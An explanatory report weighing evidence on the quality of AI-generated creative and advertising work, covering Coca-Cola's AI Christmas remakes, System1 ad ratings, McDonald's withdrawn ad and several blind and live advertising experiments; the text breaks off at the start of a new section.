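# Is AI-Made Creative and Commercial Work Any Good? The Evidence in the AI-Hype Debate

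## What is the dispute about, and how can quality be measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video in response to instructions. It reached a mass audience in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and businesses soon used it to make products and advertising, such as shop banners, app code, game artwork, songs and paperback novels. A growing share of this work now goes to AI agents, systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

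People disagree sharply about whether the results are any good. The best-known case is Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisement, which critics attacked and the company defended. Sceptics call low-quality content mass-produced with these tools "AI slop", and they suspect the industry of passing off volume as quality. Enthusiasts reply that the sceptics are judging last year's software. After a conference in Berkeley, the newsletter Understanding AI described opinion as ranging from people who expect AI to match humans soon and then rapidly improve itself to sceptics who think it practically useless.

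Some of the dispute arises because the word "AI" covers many technologies, and how well a spam filter works is no evidence about whether a chatbot can write a jingle. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, David Karpf (2026) recalls a journalist who tried to live without AI for 48 hours. The journalist gave up email because a machine-learning filter catches the spam, and tap water because utilities use AI to manage the supply. Karpf remarks that avoiding only generative AI for two days would have been trivially easy.

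### Four claims

Both sides also run together four claims that need different evidence.

- The best-case claim: AI can sometimes produce good work. One fine example is enough to prove it, and usually a person picked that example from many attempts.
- The reliability claim: AI produces good work regularly, without a person steering or repairing it.
- The acceptance claim: buyers take the result in place of human work.
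- The economy claim: society as a whole gets more goods, or better ones.

Suppose Ana, who designs posters for bakeries, asks an image generator for 200 posters and picks one. Other designers, not knowing where it came from, rate it above their own work. Ana concludes that bakeries no longer need designers, and she offers twenty of them an AI poster each, unedited and from the first attempt. Seventeen refuse, either because the picture shows a loaf they don't sell or because they ask to have the shop's name moved and the new version comes back with different bread. Ana was right that AI can make an excellent poster, but wrong that buyers would accept AI posters in place of a designer's.

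Simple arithmetic explains her mistake. Suppose only 2% of attempts are any good. The chance that 200 attempts include at least one good poster is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A tool that usually fails will therefore almost always produce a good poster for someone willing to make 200 attempts, and people who are shown only that poster don't see the failures.

AI work can also be useful to a business without being good, and widely used without increasing sales. A bakery may be happy with a dull AI poster because it costs nothing and customers only want the opening hours. If every bakery in town does the same, they may end up with more posters but sell no more bread.

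### The sceptical position

The better sceptics do not deny that AI can do good work. In *Bits In, Bits Out*, an early 2026 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel uses writing as his main example. Text was the first thing language models were good at, and writers had by then had access to them for six years. Hoel reasons that if the models were an independent source of talent, a surplus of good prose should have been the first sign of it, but he sees a shortage. He cites a study of Amazon ratings in which the average book got worse after 2022, the top 1,000 in each category improved somewhat, and the top 100 stayed as good as before. His explanation is that models imitate, so the quality of their output depends on the detail and judgement a person puts in. He argues that skilled users gain some efficiency while careless ones flood the market, and he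 expected every other field to go the same way.

In his 2025 essay *The Rage of the AI Guy*, Freddie deBoer worries less about the number of AI's errors than about their unpredictability, because if a person must check everything, AI saves little labour. Several of his examples have aged badly (he emphasises ChatGPT's loss at chess to a 1978 games console), but his point about checking does not depend on them. It bears directly on the reliability claim, and Ana's 199 rejected posters illustrate it.

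By September 2026 Karpf, still a sceptic, had conceded that programmers he respects find AI coding tools useful. He called the change "interesting, but bounded", and his worry had shifted to the claim about the economy. An AI agent had emailed him, citing one of his old articles, and offered to cut a clip from his podcast for $20. He admired how well it had tailored the message but expected a great many more such offers, because he thinks there is more money in making the internet worse than in looking after it.

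### The enthusiastic position

Matt Shumer (2026) makes the reliability claim without hedging in *Something big is happening in AI*. Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that sells AI writing tools. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to a finished product, "better than I would have done it myself", with nothing to correct. Meanwhile, the AI agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through its buttons and changes whatever looks wrong. The blog post *AI and taste* (2026) highlights a passage from the longer version of the essay in which Shumer credits the newest model with something like judgement and taste, the qualities people always said AI would lack. Shumer expects design, writing, law and finance to follow software within one to five years.

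Shumer has a commercial interest, and he was judging work he had ordered himself in a field he knows, so his testimony is weak evidence of what a stranger would pay for. Sceptics still have to answer his argument that people who formed their opinion on a free chatbot are describing software more than a year behind what paying users have.

A better-documented case comes from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Expert forecasters, AI researchers and the general public all underestimated progress. Company leaders, whom critics most often accuse of hype, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September.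 People who dismissed AI in 2024 because of its failures at the time therefore have a poor record. Todd also reports that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. He and the sceptics therefore largely agree about AI's economic effects to date, but disagree about what comes next.

The game programmer John Carmack accepts most of the enthusiasts' case but still expects people to make the best work. In remarks from April 2025 that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Carmack says he expects a single prompt to produce a playable game, a novel or a film, and the world to be far richer in content at any given price. He also expects "dedicated teams of passionate developers" to keep making much better work.

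### Why mathematics does not settle it

By December 2026, AI agents were building working software from plain descriptions, and AI had answered some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

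Within the year, this overturned Hoel's prediction that the hundred best mathematics papers of 2030 would not look spectacularly different from those of 2020. In September Hoel was already calling for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines", which makes little sense if the machines are merely overrated. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) complains that sceptics now change their arguments every week. Within days of the proof, a colleague told him that AI still lacked real creativity because it had never thought up a question as good as Riemann's.

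Häggström's complaint is fair against anyone who said that AI could never do original work, but it does not address whether an advertisement is any good. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, argues in his short essay *Verifiability* (November 2025) that AI becomes very good at whatever it can practise. To practise, a system must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically. A proof in Lean meets all three conditions. A Christmas commercial meets them badly because the season comes once a year, airtime is expensive, and no program can measure whether a family watching felt anything. Games fall in between, since a program can detect a crash but not boredom. Karpathy lists creative work among the things that lag. In his view, these differences in how well AI can practise explain the jagged frontier, the uneven pattern in which AI does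 some hard tasks well and fails others that people find easy.

Some commercial work, like mathematics, gives AI a clear measure to practise against. An online shop can count clicks on a thousand versions of a banner in an afternoon, though this only helps if clicks are what the shop wants. In mathematics, a correct proof can still be badly made. Alpöge published a four-page brief alongside the computer code but held back the AI's written draft, which was mathematically correct but ran to 250,000 pages of what Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, reports as "slop".

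### Five ways to measure quality

Nothing like Lean exists for a poster or a song, so researchers rely on substitutes.

Expert judgement is the most familiar measure of quality. In GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from tasks in 44 occupations, professionals compare a person's finished work with an AI's and choose the better one or declare a tie. Experts catch faults that amateurs miss, but they may also mark down things that no customer would notice or be won over by polish. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that outsiders know little about how these comparisons are run, including whether anything pushes the experts to think like a customer with money at stake. The tasks are also tidier than real jobs, because the AI receives one complete brief and works alone, and no client changes their mind halfway.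 Testers can instead use a list of required points when a task has checkable facts, though not for something like a jingle. The company Mercor uses such lists for banking, consulting and legal work in its APEX-Agents test, with an AI doing the marking.

A blind test, in which judges aren't told which work AI made, can measure what the audience itself thinks of the work. It also removes the label effect, the change in people's ratings of the same work when they learn that AI made it. The results still depend heavily on who chose the samples. Comparing the best of fifty AI songs with one ordinary human song tests only the best-case claim. Ratings also take little effort to give, and people who like thirty seconds of a song in a survey may not play it again the next week.

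Asking whether a client would accept the work comes closer to how the market judges it. The usual measure is the automation rate, the share of commissioned projects on which judges find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs, uses this measure. However, researchers typically ask evaluators to imagine being the client. These evaluators have not spent their own money, will not have to use the work, and do not ask for revisions, which improve much commissioned work. Tests can also underrate AI. Brand and Burnham suspect that clumsy software set-ups have made models look weaker than they are.

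Reviews and sales have the advantage of coming from real customers. But sales also depend on a product's price, its marketing and its maker's fame, and AI may have made only a small part of the product, such as the background art. Many buyers do not know how a product was made. Researchers often have to rely on AI disclosure, a maker's public statement that a product contains AI-generated material, so they count products with undisclosed AI use as human-made.

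Testing the economy claim requires figures for total use, and counts of what people release are a poor substitute. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, reports that AI-made items have flooded CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, but that hardly anyone buys them. Some sceptics make a related argument about shovelware, cheap and hastily made programs. They say that if coding has become so much faster, we should see a flood of new software. Usage figures can also mislead, because some use is not voluntary. An Amazon engineer interviewed for Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) described managers urging staff to use AI in every part of their work, with or without a reason; Amazon denies requiring it. Spending is harder to fake. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, already above the $90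 billion the forecasters predicted for the end of the year. That is strong evidence of demand for the tools, though audiences may still dislike what customers make with them.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

Any of these measures can mislead if the two groups being compared differ in some other way. The usual remedy is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people or campaigns under real conditions. For example, a shoe shop randomly shows half its website visitors an AI-made banner and the other half a designer's, then counts the shoes each group buys.

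Without random assignment, a difference between two groups may come from who chose to be in them rather than from the thing under study. This is called a selection effect. For example, if studios with tiny budgets are the most likely to use AI art, their games may sell badly because of the budgets rather than the art.

People's reports about themselves need checking too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, timed experienced programmers in 2025 and found that those using AI took 19% longer over their tasks, although they had expected to be faster. In a Danish survey, software engineers reported that AI saved them 6.5% of their time. Michigan Public reports both figures. Newer tools have long since replaced the ones used, so these figures don't show how fast programmers work today, but they are a good reason to time people's work as well as collect testimony like Shumer's.

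A similar gap exists between people's stated preferences (what they say they would choose) and their revealed preferences (what they choose when they do not know anyone is asking). A listener might tell a pollster that she would never play AI-made music, while her most-played list that month includes two AI-made songs that she thought were by a band. A record label would care more about the list, but if it were deciding whether to disclose its use of AI, it would also have to consider her answer to the pollster.

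## What does Coca-Cola's criticised AI Christmas advertisement show?

The disputed Coca-Cola advertisement is several films, all remakes of the 1995 commercial "Holidays Are Coming". The original showed a convoy of brightly lit red trucks driving through snow to a jingle as delighted onlookers watched. Its makers used real actors and physical trucks, according to Deseret News. Coca-Cola kept bringing the film back at Christmas, and The Grocer, a British trade magazine, says that for many people the festive season doesn't officially start until the truck appears. Anyone who watches a remake is therefore also watching something they have known for years, which makes the case harder to interpret than either side usually admits.

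### The 2024 remake

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released three 60-second remakes, each by a different studio, according to Marketing Brew's *Inside the making of one of Coca-Cola’s controversial holiday commercials* (2024). One came from Silverside, the AI laboratory of the advertising agency Pereira O'Dell, and another from the studio Secret Level.

Silverside said the work took two months, compared with a year for filming and conventional computer graphics. Tom's Guide's *Coca-Cola turns to AI for its Christmas ad in 2025* (2025) lists 10,000 frames and 5,000 video segments, most of which the team generated with Runway, Kling and Luma's Dream Machine, programs that produce video from instructions. Silverside added Coca-Cola's branding with its own software. TheWrap's *Coca-Cola’s Latest Holidays Ad Was Created With AI* (2024) reports that the team made 110 versions within a few days. Pereira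 O'Dell's *Coca-Cola uses AI to Revive the Iconic 'Holidays Are Coming' Ad*, the agency's own account, calls AI a creative tool "rather than the creator" and credits the agency's art directors, artists and animators.

The reception was hostile. MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad* reports that comments under the YouTube video were largely negative and that Coca-Cola then hid them. One popular comment called the film "the most soulless commercial possible". The Grocer criticised Santa's missing fingernails and the truck wheels that didn't spin. According to *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point*, an analysis by the market-research firm Forrester, creative professionals complained of an "AI sheen" on the people and objects.

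Critics also feared that such work would put people out of jobs, and they resented that developers had trained the tools on artists' work without paying for it. Alex Hirsch, a Hollywood writer, joked that Coca-Cola gets its red colour from the blood of out-of-work artists. Better images would not have resolved these objections, so the amount of anger is a poor measure of how bad the film looked.

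Coca-Cola replied that it had made the films through "a collaboration of human storytellers and the power of generative AI". The film also carried an AI disclosure, a line of small text shown for a few seconds near the beginning, which MediaPost thought was easy to miss.

### The 2025 version

The company went back to Silverside and Secret Level the next year. The new film is filled with animals, including seals, sloths and polar bears, and the only human is Santa, at the very end. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* reports that five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days. Landymore's *Coke’s New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff and 70,000 AI-Generated Clips* gives a staff of 100 in its headline. The 100 are probably everybody who worked on the campaign, including the five specialists who generated and refined the clips.

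The team produced 70,000 clips in 30 days, or about 470 per specialist per day. If it used as many as 200 of them across all the versions it released, it rejected 349 of every 350. Film crews also shoot much more than they use, so the waste isn't unusual, but a film made this way is evidence of what AI video can do at its best and hardly any evidence of how often it produces usable footage. Artists also refined and polished the clips that were kept, as The Decoder's *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI* reports, and human musicians performed the music, according to Ads of the World's *Holidays Are Coming (AI-Generated 2025 Christmas Ad)* (2025). Creative Moment's *Coca-Cola’s effort looks decent, but are the AI grinches silenced?* (2025) concedes that it is hard to know exactly how much of the film AI made.

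Speed and cost attracted Coca-Cola to AI. Manolo Arroyo, its chief marketing officer, said production took about a month instead of a year and cost less than a traditional shoot.

Critics also disliked the advertisement. Çelebi (2025), in *Coca-Cola’s new AI-generated Christmas ad shows why generative video still struggles*, reports complaints that the animation looked flat and inconsistent, and Landymore thought the new films were as bad as the old ones. A student publication at Seton Hall University pointed out a truck that changes shape and gains and loses wheels as it drives. This is a plain error that conventional animators would not make, since they build the truck once and reuse it.

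Pratik Thakar, Coca-Cola's head of generative AI, responded to the criticism in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter. He accepted that people had criticised the craftsmanship in 2024 but said it was now "ten times better", and he thought AI was worth pursuing if most consumers saw the result positively. Stash's *Is this Coke Holiday Spot the Best Pepsi Ad of All Time?* reprints his response to wider worries about jobs and human artistry: "The genie is out of the bottle". *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola’s Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash* (Mondal, 2025) reports his defence of AI as a help to storytellers.

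Online evidence on whether most consumers liked the advertisement is mixed. Deseret News cites a social-media analysis that classed 61% of commenters' sentiment as positive, while the Seton Hall article estimates 10,000 likes against 160,000 dislikes. Neither figure is strong evidence about the wider public, because both count only people who chose to react.

### "Enjoy Joy" and the film that stayed on in Britain

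In November 2026 Coca-Cola changed course in the United States with new spots, called "Enjoy Joy", that show family and friends at seasonal activities. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) presents them as a turn away from AI after the backlash. In the Spanish trade press, the headline of Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) went further, saying that the company was giving up AI in its Christmas advertisement.

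Coca-Cola's press release, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), describes one version of the advertisement for the general market and one for Hispanic audiences, both for American television, streaming and social media. In it, the company neither renounces AI nor explains a change of mind, and does not mention AI at all. The backlash may well be why Coca-Cola replaced the earlier advertisement. But the company kept using AI after the backlash of 2024, and companies also replace Christmas advertisements because they want a new one.

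The AI films continued in 2026. System1, a company that sells advertisement testing, published its ranking of the year's British Christmas advertisements on 9 December. Retail Times' *AI takes Christmas crown but human creativity dominates System1 final Christmas rankings* (2026) reports that a 60-second AI-made "Holidays Are Coming" came first. System1's *Test Your Ad Competitive Edge* explains that the company draws on a feed of television advertisements airing in Britain and the United States, so the film very probably ran on British television while Americans saw "Enjoy Joy".

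It is less certain which film this was. A repeat of the 2025 version seems most likely, since Coca-Cola has a habit of bringing "Holidays Are Coming" back, but it could also have been a shorter cut or a third remake. The claims that Coca-Cola abandoned AI and that a new AI film beat all its human-made rivals in 2026 both go beyond what is known.

### What System1 measures

System1 shows an advertisement to a panel and asks each person how it made them feel. People choose one of seven basic emotions, or neutral, from a set of pictures, and System1 argues that this quick choice resembles the way shoppers pick a brand. The panel is normally nationally representative, according to a guide to ad testing from the DMA, a marketing trade body. It is not large, at roughly 150 responses per advertisement, based on the more than 30,000 responses to more than 200 Christmas advertisements that System1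 reports in *4 Festive Themes from 2025* (2025).

System1 uses the answers to calculate a Star Rating from 1.0 to 5.9, which depends on which emotions people felt and is meant to predict long-term growth in market share. PPC Land's *System1 launches new ad ratings in the US and UK* reports that when the company launched its ratings service, one star stood for no growth and five stars for 3% or more. Only about 1% of advertisements reach five. A second figure, the Spike Rating, depends on how strongly people felt and how quickly they recognised the brand. System1's *Unwrapping Consumers Favorite US Ads of the Holiday Season* explains that the company uses it to predict sales over the next eight to ten weeks and to separate advertisements with equal stars.

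There is some evidence for the method. In 2009 System1 blind-tested campaigns whose business results the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising already had. Peter Field, who analysed the data for the institute, found that the campaigns that stirred more emotion had produced more very large business effects. System1's *Test Your Ad* reports a later study of 264 brands and more than 4,000 advertisements, in which media spending alone predicted 27% of brand growth, and media spending and the Star Rating together predicted 48%. The company is describing its own product, and even on its figures about half of growth remains unexplained. A method that works on average across thousands of advertisements can also still be wrong about a particular one.

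### What the scores show

The AI remakes of Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement got the highest possible score every year. The original also got the highest score in 2023, when Coca-Cola was still running it, according to LBB's *Coca-Cola scores exceptional Christmas double whammy* (2023).

| Christmas | Version of "Holidays Are Coming" | Star Rating | Place in System1's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
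| 2023 | 1995 original | 5.9 | |
| 2024 | AI remake | 5.9 | Second in Britain |
| 2025 | AI remake with animals | 5.9 | Britain: third early in the season, top by the end. United States: second |
| 2026 | AI-made, 60 seconds | 5.9 | First in Britain |

The British rankings for 2024 and early 2025 come from LBB's *System1 finds 2024 is most consistent Christmas of advertising yet* (2024) and System1's *The Stars of Christmas 2025* (2025). The American ranking comes from System1's *Re-Airs Reign Supreme in the 2025 Holiday Ad Rankings* (2025).

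The rankings mean little because the scores were so close. Nine brands tied at 5.9 stars in Britain in 2026, and only 0.3 stars separated first from twelfth. Seven advertisements had tied at the top of each 2025 list. Coca-Cola's first place therefore rests on the tie-break, and the panel gave Morrisons and Sainsbury's essentially the same rating. The 2024 Spike scores in Ads of Brands' *System1 Ranks the Christmas Ads with Strongest Sales Potential* also suggest that margins can be small, with Coca-Cola, Sainsbury's and Lidl all scoring 1.70, behind Aldi on 1.86.

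The 5.9 cap also means the test cannot distinguish the 1995 film from a remake that is slightly better or worse. It could have detected a much worse remake, and it found none. That is some evidence of the remakes' quality, since the average British Christmas advertisement scored 4.3 in 2026, well below the cap.

Andrew Tindall of System1 told MediaPost that the company had not mentioned AI to the 2024 viewers, and that none of them complained about Santa's fingers or the gliding wheels. The only negative emotion was contempt, from 3% of viewers, which would be four or five people on a panel of about 150. One of them wrote that the film looked AI-generated. The Grocer's report that there was not a single negative response was therefore slightly wrong. The flaws that professionals found unbearable were real, but hardly anybody on the panel remarked on them. This is strong evidence that the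 comments under the YouTube video did not represent public opinion.

The 2025 film scored 5.9 with the general audience but only 2.2 with Gen Z men and 2.5 with Gen Z women, whose most prominent complaint was that AI had made it. System1 concludes that Gen Z can often recognise AI in advertisements when other people can't. They may also have read about the film online before they saw it, so some of the low score may be a label effect, or they may be less attached to a commercial from 1995. Gen Z's score for the original film would help decide between these explanations, but System1 does not give it. Still, a maximum score from the whole country can hide a large group that disliked the work, and Coca-Cola will want to sell to that group for a long time.

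### How much credit belongs to AI?

System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* gives AI almost no credit for the 2025 result. It attributes the result to the trucks, music, Santa and snow that Coca-Cola has used for decades, and notes that viewers' happiness peaked during a shot of the trucks. MediaPost suggests that the 2024 film changed so little that some viewers may not have noticed it wasn't the original.

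Two comparisons support the idea that the advertisement scored well largely because it was familiar. In 2023 the panel gave Coca-Cola's new film, "The World Needs More Santas", 5.3 stars and the old truck commercial 5.9, so the brand's name alone was not enough to reach the maximum. Across British Christmas advertising in 2024, LBB reports an average of 5.6 stars for familiar campaigns and 3.9 for new ones. That gap is partly due to companies repeating the campaigns that worked and dropping the rest. Even so, a remake of one of Britain's best-loved commercials starts with an advantage unrelated to how its pictures were made. Forrester warned other advertisers about this, since most of them lack a century of Christmas associations to help viewers overlook the oddities.

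Sceptics should be careful with the 2026 ranking too. Retail Times, under a headline saying that human creativity dominates, stresses that Coca-Cola's was the only advertisement in the top ten made with generative AI. One in ten would be a poor result if half of the tested advertisements used AI, but a good one if only one in fifty did. Without knowing that share, we can't use the count to support either side.

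### The McDonald's film

In December 2025, McDonald's Netherlands tried something harder, an AI-made film that didn't rely on a familiar story. Its joke was that Christmas is the most terrible time of the year, and it showed shoppers suffering festive accidents before finding peace over a McDonald's meal. Viewers called it "creepy" and "poorly edited", and the company soon withdrew it. John (2025), in *Why McDonald's AI Christmas ad backfired so badly*, blames the unsettling visuals and a confusing message, and quotes a marketing strategist, Andrew Witts, who found the tone "bleak rather than festive".

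Witts put the failure down to too little human oversight, which doesn't fit the makers' account very well. Melanie Bridge, who runs the production company, The Sweetshop Films, wrote that ten people had worked on the film full-time for five weeks and that the hours "far exceeded a traditional shoot". If she is right, the film failed despite fifty person-weeks of work, and AI did not save the makers any labour.

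It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to AI. According to Deseret News, much of the criticism concerned the tone, and one user accused the film of demonising the fun parts of the holiday. A conventional crew could have shot the same gloomy script and annoyed the same people. McDonald's said it had wanted to reflect the stressful moments of a Dutch Christmas and acknowledged that many guests find the season wonderful, so its apology was largely about the message, though it also described the episode as a lesson in "the effective use of AI". The withdrawal also does not show what a panel like System1's would have thought, because the company was responding to the people who complained.

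### Did the films sell anything?

The public accounts of these films contain no sales figures. Coca-Cola's managers talk about production time, cost and consumers' reactions. System1 refers to the 2025 film's "commercial success", but it means high Star and Spike Ratings, which are predictions of growth and sales. Even strong December sales would be hard to attribute to the films, because Coca-Cola also had its truck tour, seasonal packaging and supermarket promotions.

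Comparing Britain, where the AI film runs at Christmas 2026, with the United States, where "Enjoy Joy" runs, wouldn't settle the matter, because the two countries differ in far more than the advertisement, from the price of a can to how attached people are to the trucks. Coca-Cola could learn much more from a field experiment within one country, of the kind researchers have run with other advertisers' work. The company could show the 1995 film in some randomly chosen towns and an AI remake in the others, then compare how much Coke each group bought. Using the same trucks, tune and snow in both films would largely remove nostalgia from the comparison, but if the remake sold more, the credit would still belong to both the AI and the artists who chose and repaired its clips.

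## Do AI-made advertisements work as well as human-made ones?

Coca-Cola's films are a poor guide to AI advertising in general because their viewers already loved the trucks and the tune. Researchers have made fairer comparisons, mostly with cheap online advertisements that have a picture and a line or two of text. An advertiser can run dozens of these at once and count the reactions.

### Asking people to choose

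*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two blind tests of advertisements for a phone called Xphone. In one, 400 Americans compared slogans aimed at people with particular personality traits, such as openness to new experiences. The human slogans came from an earlier academic study, and GPT-3.5, already an old model, wrote the AI ones. The result was a tie, with 51.1% choosing an AI slogan and 48.9% a human one. A human wrote the most popular slogan.

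The other test used complete advertisements and newer tools. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote candidate texts, Midjourney made the pictures, and a researcher with no advertising training picked the versions to use. Each of 800 Americans saw an AI advertisement beside a human-made one that used the same selling technique. This time 59.1% preferred the AI version. Its lead was largest for appeals to expert authority (63.0%) and to popularity (62.5%), smaller for logical argument (59.5%), and negligible for limited-time offers (51.5%).

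The test used a good sample of 800 Americans, but they judged only four pairs of advertisements. The result is strong evidence for those pairs, but it says little about AI advertising in general. A better designer for the human advertisements in two of the pairs might have reversed it.

After choosing the advertisement they preferred, participants had to say which one AI had made. About 58% were right, not much better than chance. Of those who guessed wrongly, 71.5% had preferred the AI advertisement, against 50.3% of those who guessed correctly, a 21.2-point gap called the "detection penalty". Meguellati and colleagues argue that AI won despite this penalty, because 50.3% is still higher than the 40.9% that human advertisements received overall. But that compares participants who identified the AI advertisement with all participants. Within the first group, 235 preferred the AI advertisement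 and 232 preferred the human one, almost a tie.

Those 235 people, 29.4% of the sample, had not been told which advertisement was AI-made, although the paper describes them as choosing AI despite knowing its origin. They guessed after choosing, and with only two options, many people guess correctly by luck. The penalty may also arise because people who dislike an advertisement decide for that reason that a machine made it. The individual pairs don't fit a simple penalty either. Participants identified the AI advertisement most often in the popularity pair (75.5%), where it won easily, and least often in the limited-offer pair (31%), where it barely won.

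### A live test on X

Unlike survey participants, who have to pick one of the advertisements shown, people scrolling through a social network can ignore them all. Live tests therefore usually report the click rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited 2,234 people online and randomly paired each with either another person or an AI agent. The participants had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, rewrite the text, and choose or generate pictures. Teams of two people could also generate pictures with DALL-E 3, so the experiment compares an AI partner with a human partner, not AI advertisements with ones made without AI.

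People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people without one. Independent raters scored the text of the AI-assisted advertisements 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale but their pictures 0.14 points lower, an example of the "jagged frontier", or AI's uneven ability across tasks. The AI-assisted advertisements also resembled one another more.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on X in early 2025, in 400 campaigns of five. Each campaign had its own set of ZIP codes, so no two competed for the same audience. The advertisements drew 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. Those by human–AI teams did about as well as those by human pairs on clicks, cost per click (about $7.50 on average) and how long people who clicked spent reading the report. The estimate for clicks is fairly precise, since the margin of error runs from the AI partner lowering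 the click rate by about 6% to raising it by about 4%.

The raters' scores predicted how well the advertisements performed. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) estimate that when a human–AI team's advertisement had text that scored one standard deviation higher, it got 7.0% more clicks. A picture that scored one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9% lower cost per click, a difference of about 30 cents. But the AI partner improved the text by much less than a standard deviation, which Ju and Aral calculate corresponds to only about 1% more clicks.

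The participants were ordinary members of the public, so the experiment shows that one amateur with a 2024 model could match two amateurs, which halves the labour. It doesn't show how that amateur would compare with a professional designer. It also had no group of people working alone without AI, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. The researchers gave each agent a random personality through its instructions, and the worst combination, an extraverted person with an agent told to be conscientious, lowered the rated quality by 0.39 standard deviations.

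### Sixteen billion views on Taboola

Taboola places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023 it gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2 and captions with GPT-3.5. For *AI in disguise* (2025), Exner, Hartmann and colleagues obtained records of more than 16 billion views of about 305,000 advertisements from that summer. They wanted a large set because a researcher who compares one AI-made advertisement with one human-made advertisement can find either one better, depending on which pair they pick. The four Xphone pairs have the same problem.

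The researchers concentrated on campaigns in which the same advertiser had started both AI and human-made pictures for the same product on the same day. This gave them 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers. Across all views combined, the AI pictures had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for the human-made ones. The AI rate was 17% higher, which amounts to 110 extra clicks per 100,000 views.

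Even those 110 clicks may be a selection effect, for example if the firms that used the most AI pictures sell things that attract more clicks anyway. When Exner and colleagues compared each advertisement only with others in its own matched set, the advantage disappeared. They estimated slightly fewer clicks for AI pictures, with a margin of error from about 19% fewer to about 6% more.

AdNews' *Study* (2026) reports that Taboola commissioned the research and describes the AI advertisements as performing "just as well". That is a little too strong for such a wide margin. Even a rough tie benefits the advertiser, because an AI picture costs far less to make.

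### Where AI advertisements won

Other live tests found clear gains for AI, usually when a company let audiences choose among many AI versions. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura describe one such system in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*. An image generator makes pictures, one program predicts how many people will click on each, and another predicts whether the company would find it suitable for the brand. The system uses each round of test results to select what to test next.

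INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports an Instagram test for an outdoor-activities company. The AI system's pictures had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's and 0.78% for those of an AI that optimised only for beauty. Eighteen months later, without any retraining, the system's pictures got 3.38% and the company's human-made campaign at the time got 3.24%.

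| Comparison | Human-made: clicks per 100,000 views | AI-made: clicks per 100,000 views | Extra clicks | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboola, before matching | 650 | 760 | 110 | 17% |
| Instagram, first test | 650 | 980 | 330 | 51% |
| Instagram, 18 months later | 3,240 | 3,380 | 140 | 4% |

The 4% gain on Instagram brought in more extra clicks than the 17% gain on Taboola, because Instagram's click rate was much higher to begin with. The repeat took place in the booking season, when the human-made pictures did about five times as well as the designer's had in the first test. Timing evidently mattered far more than who made the picture. The AI pictures' "dramatic" win in the first test was over a single designer, and their advantage was small in the repeat.

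Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tested advertising text in a similar way. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve texts that people had written. A second model, trained on the results of old advertising experiments, ranked the attempts, and the language model used the ranking to try again. After a human review, the team ran 10 human texts and 40 AI rewrites live, gradually showing the better-performing ones more often. The best rewrite got 45.1% more engagement than the best human text. Two further experiments found gains of 46.7% and 36.2%.

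The detailed results support live testing at least as much as they support AI. Only six of the 40 AI rewrites beat the best human text. The text that the ranking model rated highest finished 43rd out of 50 in the live test, so a company that relied on the model alone would have run one of the worst texts. Because AI rewrites made up four fifths of the entries, they would have taken the top six places about a quarter of the time by chance if the two groups had been equally good. A 45% lead is harder to attribute to chance, although the best of 50 measured results is usually partly due to luck.

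Ana, the poster designer, had the same problem when she sent bakeries her first attempts. Meta deals with it by making many attempts and letting the public reject most of them. This works well for a company with millions of viewers, but a bakery can't copy it.

### Tests of one AI system against another

Several experiments from 2026 no longer ask whether AI can match people. They measure how much one AI system improves on another.

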